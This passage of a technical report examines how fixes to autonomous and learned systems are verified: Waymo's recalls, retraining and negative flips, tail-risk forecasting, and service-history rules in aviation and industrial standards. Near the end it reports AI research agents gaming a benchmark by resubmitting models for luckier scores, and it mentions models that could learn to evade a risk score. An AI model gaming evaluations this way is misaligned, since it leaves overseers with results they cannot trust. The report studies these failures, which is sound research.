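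| Explanation | What the data should show in violations after the fix | What should happen to violations per bus encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong diagnosis | The same cause as before the fix, and it is not the one Waymo named | Little or no change |
| Incomplete fix | Cars still moving off to clear the way, perhaps only in certain situations | A fall, with the same kind of violation remaining |
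| Several causes | No cars moving off to clear the way, but other causes about as frequent as before | A fall, with a different mix of violations |

NHTSA asked for most of the data needed to tell them apart. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, the time of any request for remote assistance, and Waymo's assessment of the cause. It also asked for a description of every relevant software change since March 2020. An analyst could use the number of encounters and the software versions to calculate a violation rate for each release, which the public figures do not allow.

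Waymo could also test the fix more directly by running both the old and the new software on the recorded sensor data from each violation. If the new software waits in all 12 cases that Waymo linked to the fault, the fix works on at least those cases. If it also waits in the pre-fix cases that Waymo did not link to the fault, the diagnosis was probably too narrow rather than wrong. A replay cannot show everything, because the recorded traffic does not react when the car behaves differently.

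The best explanation of the public evidence is that the failures had several causes. One was the remote assistant's mistake, which the fix did not address. Other causes were probably present before the fix too. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before 20 August cannot have come from the August release. Hafezizadeh said that some cars in Austin did not stop before they reached the bus, which suggests that the software had not recognised the signals. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests the same.

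The fix may also have been incomplete. On 19 December, a month after the fix, a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. From outside, this looks much like the 22 September case that Waymo traced to the original fault. Only the car's internal data can show whether the cause was the same.

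A completely wrong diagnosis is the least likely of the three, since Waymo had identified a specific mechanism that fitted the timing. But even if Waymo diagnosed the 12 citations correctly, that did not justify its claim, made when it announced the recall, that its updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". The claim covers every reason a car might pass a bus, whereas the fix dealt with only one of them.

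A broader fix might have been possible. In each violation, whatever the cause, the software let the car move while a stop arm was out. Waymo could have required the car to wait until it detected that the arm was folded and the lights were off, with no exception for blocked traffic or a remote assistant's answer. This rule would prevent failures that nobody had diagnosed, much as the Therac-25's final hardware circuit cut off an excessive pulse whatever had caused it. But it would also strand cars behind a broken-down bus, and it would not help a car that failed to recognise the bus.

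### What a period without citations proves

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo responded to news of the recall query by saying it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is asking whether the November 2025 fix was adequate, but Waymo's reply was about how its cars behave now. It is quite possible that the fix was inadequate and that later changes solved the problem.

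The end of March to 9 November is about 32 weeks, but school buses don't run during the summer holidays. If Austin's 2026 school calendar was similar to the year before, about 20 of the 32 weeks were school weeks. By the 3/T rule, 20 weeks without a citation give 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.15 citations a week, or about five in a school year. Counting all 32 weeks would lower the limit to 0.09, but only by including weeks when Waymo's cars had no school buses to pass.

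Fleet size also matters, because twice as many cars meet about twice as many buses. The table shows what can be concluded from the 20 weeks if Waymo's average Austin fleet since March was smaller than in autumn 2025, the same size or larger. The limits are for a fleet of the autumn 2025 size, which received about 1.5 citations a week.

| Austin fleet since March 2026 | Equivalent school weeks for the autumn 2025 fleet | Citations per week, 95% upper limit | Reduction from autumn 2025 |
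| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the size | 10 | 0.30 | at least 80% |
| Same size | 20 | 0.15 | at least 90% |
| Twice the size | 40 | 0.075 | at least 95% |

Zero citations in 20 school weeks is good evidence of a real improvement in Austin, if Waymo's statement is accurate and the district kept recording violations in the same way. At the rate between the November fix and mid-January, there would have been about 18, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Something important therefore changed after mid-January. Waymo cannot use the weeks without citations as evidence for the November fix, because violations continued in December and January, after that fix was made. The improvement might come from later software, better instructions to remote assistants, or routes that avoid bus stops, and each would need different evidence that it will last.

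Citations are weaker evidence of safety outside Austin. Without a camera on the bus, a violation is likely to go unrecorded unless a driver or police officer reports it. Suppose that Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week across the country, or 60,000 in 20 school weeks. If every violation led to a citation, no citations in that time would show that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one bus in 20,000. If only one violation in ten led to a citation, it would show only that they wrongly pass fewer than one in 2,000. Waymo's own monitoring should find far more violations than the police do, so the number it has found since March would be more informative than the number of citations.

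### Restricting operation until the cause is known

On 20 November 2025 the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Four days later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused the district's demand. Even if applied only on school days, the restriction would have covered about a quarter of the hours in a week, including both rush hours.

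Waymo had a reasonable argument for refusing. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so if passengers switched to human-driven cars for those hours, more people might be hurt. Human drivers also often pass school buses. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said his department had issued more than 7,000 citations to human drivers, compared with 24 to Waymo.

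That comparison depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. If both figures cover the same period, Waymo received about 0.34% of the citations. Its cars did better than the average vehicle only if they accounted for more than 0.34% of the encounters, and their share of encounters is not public. Pickford instead compared Waymo with other cited drivers. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, but Waymo received two dozen citations. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, whose many cars can each meet several buses a day. Still, all of those cars run the same software, and a citation is supposed to change the driver's behaviour.

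Waymo restricted its service more readily in 2026, when its cars began to enter construction zones on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for a closed ramp into planned roadworks. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' information about closures and their response to them.

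On 18 May seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned ramp closures would probably not have helped. As with the school buses, the same dangerous behaviour had more than one cause, and the April measures dealt with only some of them.

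The school bus and freeway failures may share a deeper cause. The software prioritized clearing the way over waiting at school buses, and avoiding other hazards over staying out of freeway roadworks. Each time, Waymo corrected the priorities for the situation that had gone wrong. If the underlying weakness is in how the software weighs competing aims, engineers should look for other pairs it ranks badly before one causes a failure on the road. This is an inference from two short descriptions, and Waymo has not said that the faults are related.

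After the May cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The remedy was broader than the one in April. With the new software, cars recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they may be in one. Remote assistants can also do more to help a car that has entered one anyway. Slowing down is especially useful because it limits the harm even if the car entered the zone in a way nobody foresaw.

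Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May, but on only three dates, and cars that make the same mistake on the same day are not independent evidence. If each date counts as one event, there were three events in about 37 days. The fleet would need about 37 more days without an event, in similar conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all.

Waymo responded fastest to the problem of flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. When Waymo filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still developing the final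 remedy.

To impose this restriction, Waymo only had to know roughly where and when floods were likely, not why the software had failed to stop the car. The same approach could have worked for school buses, which run at known times on known routes. Keeping cars off streets with scheduled stops during those hours would have cost Waymo much less than suspending the whole service. However, buses also stop traffic on their way between neighbourhoods. The main gap in the flood restriction is water that arrives without warning, for example from a burst pipe.

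A restriction reduces failures by reducing exposure. If Waymo's cars avoid likely floods for six months and none drives into deep water, that shows the restriction is working, but it provides almost no evidence about how the software would handle a flood. When the final remedy is ready and the cars return to those roads, they will start with almost no record of safe encounters with floodwater.

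## Retraining experiments: does the error go away, and what else changes?

AECL removed the Therac-25's counter fault by changing one instruction. Engineers can rarely correct a learned model this way. When a tug's detection model misses a crouching person, the mistake comes from the model's weights, perhaps millions of numbers that training adjusted together. The program that runs the model has done its arithmetic correctly. The model uses the same weights to recognise standing people, trolleys and empty tarmac. Engineers can seldom tell which weights caused a particular miss, or change those weights without affecting other cases.

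Engineers usually repair a model by retraining it, which means changing the training data and letting the training procedure find new weights. They don't choose the weights themselves, so they can't trace the effects of the change as they would in ordinary code. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 paper from the University of York, that even small changes to the data may affect a model in ways nobody can predict.

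### The diagnosis inside a retraining fix

For the four tug incidents that involved crouching people, a retraining fix might go like this:

1. The engineers collect recordings of the failures.
2. They look for something the failures share, and guess that the training data contained too few examples of it.
3. They gather and label more images of crouching people and add them to the data.
4. They train the model again, either from scratch or starting from the old weights.
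5. They test the new model on the four recordings and on a general test set.
6. If both results look good, they release it.

The second step contains the diagnosis, which is easy to overlook because nobody writes it down as a claim. Too little data is only one possible cause of the error. *Planning for Mistakes* also lists low-quality or biased data, missing features, and models that fit their training examples too closely or too loosely. For instance, the four people might all have been at the blurred edge of the camera's view, or labellers might have marked crouching people as luggage.

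A good result in the fifth step does not confirm the diagnosis, because retraining can fix a failure for unrelated reasons. To check further, the engineers can test the model on variants it has never seen, such as people crouching in other clothes, places and light. They can also train a control model in the same way but without the added images. They can repeat each training run several times, because training usually involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the images.

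The table shows invented results from such an experiment. Each row gives the range over five training runs.

| Training data | Crouching people missed, out of 200 | Seated people missed, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 34–43 | 50–58 |
| Original data and 2,000 more images of standing people | 31–40 | 48–57 |
| Original data and 2,000 images of crouching people | 8–13 | 47–56 |

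The improvement clearly came from the images of crouching people, since extra images of standing people hardly helped. But the model misses seated people as often as before. The gap in the data was probably wider than the engineers guessed, perhaps covering everyone low to the ground, and the fix dealt with only part of the failure type.

An experiment by Yan, Xiong and colleagues in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) shows why the control matters. They trained the same image classifier twice on the same data. The two models had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the images the second was wrong where the first had been right. The second must therefore also have corrected the first model's errors on 6.39% of the images, about a fifth of those errors. If the tugs' model behaved similarly, retraining it on unchanged data would have about a 60% chance of fixing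 at least one of the four failures.

### Negative flips

Yan and colleagues at Amazon coined the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose engineers test two releases on the same 10,000 cases, and errors fall from 500 to 400.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
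| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update cured 250 errors and introduced 150. The improvement is real, because two equally good models would very rarely split the 400 changed cases so unevenly. Yet more than a third of the new model's errors are in cases that the old one handled. The negative flip rate is 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. (Some researchers divide by the 9,500 cases the old model got right, which gives 1.6%.)

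These flips belong in the new-faults term, the last in the sum for the future failure rate. They also weaken a fly-fix-fly argument in a way that the error rate does not show, because ground staff who have worked beside the tugs for a year know roughly when to keep clear of them, and this knowledge no longer fits the new release. The total number of errors does not show severity either. If the 250 fixed errors were needless stops and the 150 new ones are failures to detect people, the update has made the tugs more dangerous.

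Yan and colleagues measured flips for several kinds of update. The table gives percentages of all test images. The share of cured errors is calculated from the other columns.

| Update | Error rate before and after | Errors cured | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same network, trained again | 30.24 → 30.29 | 6.39 | 6.44 |
| Larger network | 30.24 → 25.85 | 9.28 | 4.89 |
| Twice as many images per category | 28.58 → 23.65 | 8.91 | 3.98 |
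| Twice as many categories | 19.30 → 23.65 | 3.70 | 8.05 |

Adding images is the change most similar to retraining a model to fix an error. It fixed more than two errors for each one it introduced, which is a good result for a photo collection but might not be for a vehicle. Adding categories made the model worse on the existing ones. A developer who trains a model to recognise a new kind of object should therefore retest it on the old kinds.

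Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent flips either. Nor does a case become safe because it is in the training data. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues found an even higher relative flip rate on the training images than on the test images. (The relative rate divides the flips by the number that would occur if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the example of 10,000 cases, that number is 4% of 9,500, or 380, so the relative rate is 39%.)

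Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

penalty for one image = (α + β if the old model was right) × distance between the two models' outputs

The best results came with α = 1 and β = 5, which penalized departures from the old model six times as heavily where the old model was right. For two copies of the same network, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The weights have to be chosen carefully, because with β = 20 the flip rate went back up to 6.94%. The method also helped little when the number of categories doubled, cutting the flip rate only from 8.05% to just over 7%.

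Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, in both the old and the new system, lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, and the error rate to about 26%. But the vehicle would then have to run 16 networks instead of one.

### Updates to language models

Negative flips have not disappeared as models have improved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of openly available language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The five updates they focused on raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each one also broke some answers that had been correct. On one set of 164 programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those working solutions, or at least 8% of them. In another example, a model that had correctly named the blue whale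 as the loudest animal on Earth answered "howler monkey" after an update.

The study mainly aimed to predict which answers would flip. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated where the old model's confidence had been low, but on the programming problems its confidence predicted flips little better than guessing. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time, but this test covered only questions the old model had answered correctly. A developer cannot identify those questions in service without knowing the right answers. On all the questions in the set, the figure was between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

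Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they discuss, the better warning signal caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. Only one example showed a clear net gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

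Some apparent flips are only noise. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and an update changes nothing, asking each version once will produce a negative flip 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Sheng and Lu avoided this randomness by having each model always choose its most likely next word. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asks each model version 2,000 questions ten times each, and counts a question as worse only if the drop is larger than random variation would usually produce. If an update changed nothing, about 2.5% of the questions, or 50 of the 2,000, would still be counted as worse by chance, so only the number above that can be attributed to the update.

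An update can also make a model worse in ways that an ordinary test set does not reveal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes flips in robustness, where a small deliberate change to an input can fool the new model but did not fool the old one. Waymo's school-bus fault had a similar effect to a negative flip, although it arose from two features interacting rather than from one model's answer.

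### What each remedy guarantees

Developers have several ways to limit what an update breaks, and they offer very different guarantees.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression set, a list of cases that every release must pass | Correct behaviour on the listed cases | Flips in any other case |
| Training that penalises flips | Nothing for any particular case | Flips become rarer but still occur |
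| Keeping the old model and adding only an option to abstain | No new wrong answers | Needless abstention where the old answer was right |
| Local model editing | Nothing until engineers test the edit | Side effects on related and unrelated cases |
| Provable repair | Correct output for every input the engineers specified | Flips in any other input |
| Conventional safety monitor | A limit on behaviour, whatever the model outputs | Hazards the monitor cannot sense, and needless stops |

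A regression set can also support a statistical claim if its cases are a random sample of real use and played no part in training. By the 3/T rule, no flips in 10,000 such cases gives 95% confidence that fewer than three cases in 10,000 flip. A fleet that meets people a million times a year could still have up to 300 flips a year. A list of past incidents is worth keeping too, but it is not a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

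*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts that Xie and colleagues first required the flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. To make the problem trainable, they relaxed this limit into a penalty term in the training objective, as in focal distillation. This weaker requirement lets training accept some flips in exchange for other improvements, so the developer still has to measure how many remain.

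The same paper proposes ReFrain, which leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option of declining to answer. For a tug, the equivalent would be an update that can make it stop where the old release would have driven on, but never the reverse. This works well for failures in which the tug should have stopped. It can't help where stopping is dangerous, and it would not let the tug learn anything new.

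Local editing changes a small part of the model to alter its output for one input, with the aim of keeping its other outputs the same. Provable repair calculates a change guaranteed to correct the model's outputs for the specified inputs. This is easiest in the last layer, because the model's output depends linearly on that layer's weights.

Suppose that the last layer computes a score from two internal quantities, a and b, and the tug brakes if the score is positive:

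score = 2a − b

For the missed crouching person, a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is −1. The smallest change to the weights that raises it to 0.1 gives

new score = 2.11a − 0.67b

The repair provably works for that input. But it lowers the score of another person, for whom a = −0.4 and b = −1, from 0.2 to about −0.17, so the tug no longer brakes for them. If the engineers add this person to the specification, the smallest repair that gives both people a score of 0.1 has weights of −2 and 0.7, which reverses the influence of both quantities on every other decision. Real models have many more weights, so engineers can usually repair them with less effect on other decisions. The proof still covers only what the engineers specified, so it doesn't cover unseen failure types.

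A conventional monitor works differently because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A tug moving at 3 metres a second that takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres a second every second needs this distance to stop:

3 × 0.2 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.85 metres

If a laser scanner triggers the brakes whenever anything is within 2.85 metres ahead, the tug will stop before it reaches a stationary person, even if the detection model misses them. Retraining the model does not change this guarantee, although the tug will rely on the scanner more often if the new model is worse. The guarantee depends on the scanner registering the person, and it is weaker for someone who steps in from the side. The tug will also stop for blowing rubbish. A car at road speeds has a much longer stopping distance, and it could hardly drive in a city if it braked for everything within that distance.

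### When a test set stops being a test

In the example of 10,000 cases, the old model made 500 errors. If engineers add those 500 cases to the training data and leave them in the test set, the new model could memorise all 500 answers, make 150 new errors and score an error rate of 1.5%. Engineers would learn almost nothing from that rate about how the model handles new cases of the kinds that failed. If they remove the 500 from the test set, only cases that the old model got right remain. They can still use these to count flips, but they can't tell from them whether retraining has fixed any type of failure.

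The set also loses value when engineers use it to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose that 20 candidates would each miss 10% of crouching people, and the team tests them all on 100 recordings of crouching people. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will miss only about five by luck. Reporting its score would halve the apparent failure rate, even though the model is no better than the others. In a fly-fix-fly programme that runs for years, engineers repeat this choice with every release.

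The solution is to withhold some recordings from all engineers until the release is final, and to replace them after use. If the failure is common, the team only has to pay for more recordings. But if it has happened just four times, engineers may need every recording to understand the cause, in which case the team will have to stage new failures or wait for more to occur.

### Do the fixes hold on new cases?

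*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this for ten kinds of language-model failure, including deception, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and applied them to small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The human researchers kept back another benchmark that the agents never knew about.

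In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the fixes had made no difference outside the benchmarks the agents worked on, the chance of this result would have been only about one in a thousand. The gains also carried over to larger models and to nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that probes a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. An ordinary fly-fix-fly repair is closer to this last case, because engineers write it for a single incident and test it on that incident.

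The fixes reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Two single runs tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The full set-up closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score in one run and 29% in the other. In the military projection models, this corresponds to a fix effectiveness of about 0.2 to 0.3 on those tests.

Chen and colleagues also rejected a method if it significantly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check detects a fall in the average score but not individual answers that change from right to wrong. The update that fixed 250 errors and introduced 150 would have passed easily. They acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. When they had agents work on a more capable model, they had them address all ten failures together, because fixing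 one can worsen another.

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to test further, so they stopped treating it as the final test for that method and relied on Petri instead. They warn that the agents' best score is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150. Some agents tried to exploit this effect by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved such resubmissions.

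The paper limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has no such limit in its title. The narrower wording is more accurate because the method needs several good benchmarks for each failure, and no benchmarks exist for a failure type nobody has seen.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test

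The Good-Turing estimate of unseen failures needs some observed failures to work with. A method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 can use near misses instead. It gives every test input a risk score that shows how close the model came to failing. For a language model that should never reveal a password, the score is

risk score = −log(−log p)

where p is the probability that the model reveals it. The method ranks the inputs by score, fits a straight line to the highest ones and extends it to rarer inputs. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

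| How rare the input is | Risk score | Chance of failure on that input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly produce no failures, but the trend suggests that the worst input in a million would cause one about a fifth of the time. This estimate is far more informative than a clean test result, provided the trend line stays straight and the test inputs include every dangerous kind.

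Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can go wrong. Random variation in the test scores usually makes it too pessimistic. If the real trend bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the system in service receives a rare, dangerous kind of input that was absent from the test, the forecast will be too low, because ordinary inputs carry no information about it. When they tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested. This is a small version of the heavy-tail problem that Koopman expects in driving.

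No forecaster can recover information that the test scores do not contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test scores, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This training could reduce the error by making the model riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the error fell by almost 90%, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score.

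In the password task, only 0.32% of prompts were of the most dangerous kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary safety training. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to perform better. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

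These results are promising for developers who can already collect examples of the rare kinds and need to make repeated forecasts from small tests. Developers would still need to find those kinds first. The trained models had at most eight billion parameters, and the main tasks were artificial. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from the trained models and found no leaks, and they recommend doing such checks with measurements that weren't used in training.

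### Reusing evidence after a small change

AMLAS, a York method for building a safety case for a learned component, has six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, verification and deployment. Picardi and colleagues say that any retraining currently means repeating all six, as if the model were entirely new. They start from AMLAS but want the work to be proportionate to the change.

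Their proposal, transfer assurance, borrows from transfer learning, in which engineers keep most of a network's layers fixed and retrain only a few. In the same way, parts of the safety case would stay fixed while assessors re-examined the rest:

1. While building the first safety case, the developer identifies the assumptions it depends on and sets up monitors for them.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or engineers want to change the model, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They may decide to restrict operation instead of retraining.
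3. If they do retrain, they choose a method that limits how much of the safety case they must redo, then update the model, the safety case and the monitors together.

One of their examples shows why the monitors matter even if the model never changes. A classifier is right 87% of the time and encounters the relevant object once every ten hours, so it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If conditions change and it encounters the object every two hours, it will make a mistake about once every 15 hours. A monitor that counts encounters can detect the change without checking whether any single answer was right.

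The proposal is sensible for evidence that does not depend on the weights. If the tugs still work on the same tarmac, updating the detection model does not change the list of hazards or the required stopping distance. The proposal is much harder to justify for test results. Fixed layers still produce the same internal quantities, but changing the last layer can reverse a decision, as the two-weight repair did. Yan and colleagues found a flip rate of 7.8% between two models that started from the same pretrained weights. Picardi and colleagues present a concept rather than a trial, so there is no measurement yet of how much work the proposal saves or how often it would miss a problem.

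Developers could reduce the work by running the old and new models on the same stored recordings and reviewing only the cases where they disagree. Every negative flip is a disagreement, so this finds all the flips in the recordings without anyone labeling the rest. If the models disagreed on 4% of a million recordings, reviewers would have 40,000 to examine. They would miss errors that both models share and anything the fleet has never recorded. Developers should also set the acceptable number of flips before seeing the results, and might do so in a plan for future model changes that a regulator approves in advance. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on an update will be tempted to accept 150 new errors.

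## What existing standards and regulators accept as evidence from service

Several industries have rules for when a maker may use a product's service record as evidence of safety. Most of these rules are designed for products that have stopped changing, so the maker must either leave the product unchanged or show that the record still applies after each update. Under a newer approach, US medical regulators approve a plan for future changes before the maker carries them out.

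### Service history in aviation

Airliner software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. European regulators accept it under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. DO-178C mostly governs how developers write and check software. Its software levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. If a developer lacks some of the required evidence, perhaps because it bought the software from another industry, it can offer "product service history" instead.

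Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, say the developer then has to show that the software stayed under configuration control throughout, so that each hour of service can be matched to a version. For every change, the developer also has to work out whether the hours before it still apply. They wrote the report at the avionics maker Thales under an FAA contract, and it is not FAA policy.

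The operating conditions during the service period also have to resemble those of the new product. The developer compares the hardware, operating modes and inputs, and shows that every function it wants credit for was used in service. Code that was inactive during the service period must stay inactive in the new product, because the record contains no evidence about it.

Problem reporting must also be complete. The developer explains how it detected, recorded and classified problems, accounts for any rise in their number, and confirms that it has corrected every one that affects safety. According to DO-248C, a companion document, if a safety problem came from a weakness in the development process, the developer has to look for other faults with the same origin. It loses the credit if the corrections could have introduced new defects, but can keep it if it shows that the problem was an isolated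 lapse.

These rules address most of the conditions for a fly-fix-fly argument, including correct diagnosis and the absence of new faults. DO-278A, the equivalent for ground-based air traffic systems, comes close to restarting the count of service hours, because a failure can invalidate all the hours before its correction.

DO-178C sets no minimum number of hours, so each developer has to agree on a number with the regulator. Some related documents give figures. ED-153, a European guideline for air navigation software, specifies a year without a failure at its second-highest assurance level and six months at the next. It does not accept service experience at the highest level. By the 3/T rule, a year without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in about 2,900 hours.

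Mutuel and colleagues propose more than a million flight hours for level A, 10,000 for level B, 100 for level C and one for level D. A million hours without a failure rules out only rates above one failure in about 330,000 hours, while the usual target for the most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from other evidence. Mutuel and colleagues combine the hours with a separate estimate of the system's safety, and they say the method needs more research.

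*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) defends short records with the same staged argument as Rushby's. The Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million flights by then. Flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand, but that would be enough to forecast the first few months of service.

In practice, most service records fail the existing criteria. When Mutuel and colleagues turned the criteria into a chain of yes-or-no questions, most paths ended with the developer discarding the service history. They thought the method was usable only at level D, where a failure has minor effects.

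### Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. Makers normally follow the standard's development rules, but a product developed without them can still qualify as "proven in use".

*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that the required hours come from applying the 3/T rule to the lowest failure rate in each range. It works through the figures for SIL 2, and the same formula gives the figures for the other levels.

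| Level | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

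These figures apply to functions that work continuously or often. For a function needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses the number of demands instead, and SIL 2 requires 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence.

Experts differ on how many hours of service are required. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) puts the requirement for SIL 1 at 300,000 hours, a tenth of the figure in the table. The lower figure matches the highest failure rate permitted for SIL 1, while the table's matches the lowest. One reason for using the lowest rate, suggested by Analog Devices, is that a component is usually only one part of a safety function, so it should account for no more than a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole function.

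Under IEC 61508, all the hours in service must come from the same version. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually counts as a different one after its bugs are fixed. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says that both the compiled program and the chip it runs on must be identical. So IEC 61508 does not really accept fly-fix-fly arguments. Only the final version's failure-free operation counts, so the maker gets no credit for the faults it found and fixed, and does not have to prove that it diagnosed them correctly.

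The railway signalling standard EN 50129 seems much more lenient. Schäbe and Braband quote the 2003 edition as recommending, without further explanation, a million hours over at least two years for its two highest safety integrity levels. By the table's figures, a million hours would not be enough even for SIL 1. The recommendation is easier to defend as a supplement to other evidence than as proof of a failure rate.

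The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) reports that voting on part 7 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but still lists the part as in development. The new part 7 revises the annex on proven in use, with new explanations and examples. According to IEC, the new software part adds requirements for regression testing and a separate annex on data-driven systems.

### Road vehicles: ISO 26262 and UL 4600

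ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars, and part 8 of its 2018 edition has a proven-in-use clause. The standard's integrity levels run from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Under the clause, a component needs 12 million hours of service without a relevant incident for ASIL A, 120 million for B or C, and 1.2 billion for D. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would reach the ASIL D figure in a little over three years.

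Analog Devices points out that ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, ISO 26262 requires 12 million hours without failure, while IEC 61508 requires 30 million. A component failing at exactly the target rate has a 30% chance of passing the ISO test, compared with 5% for the IEC one.

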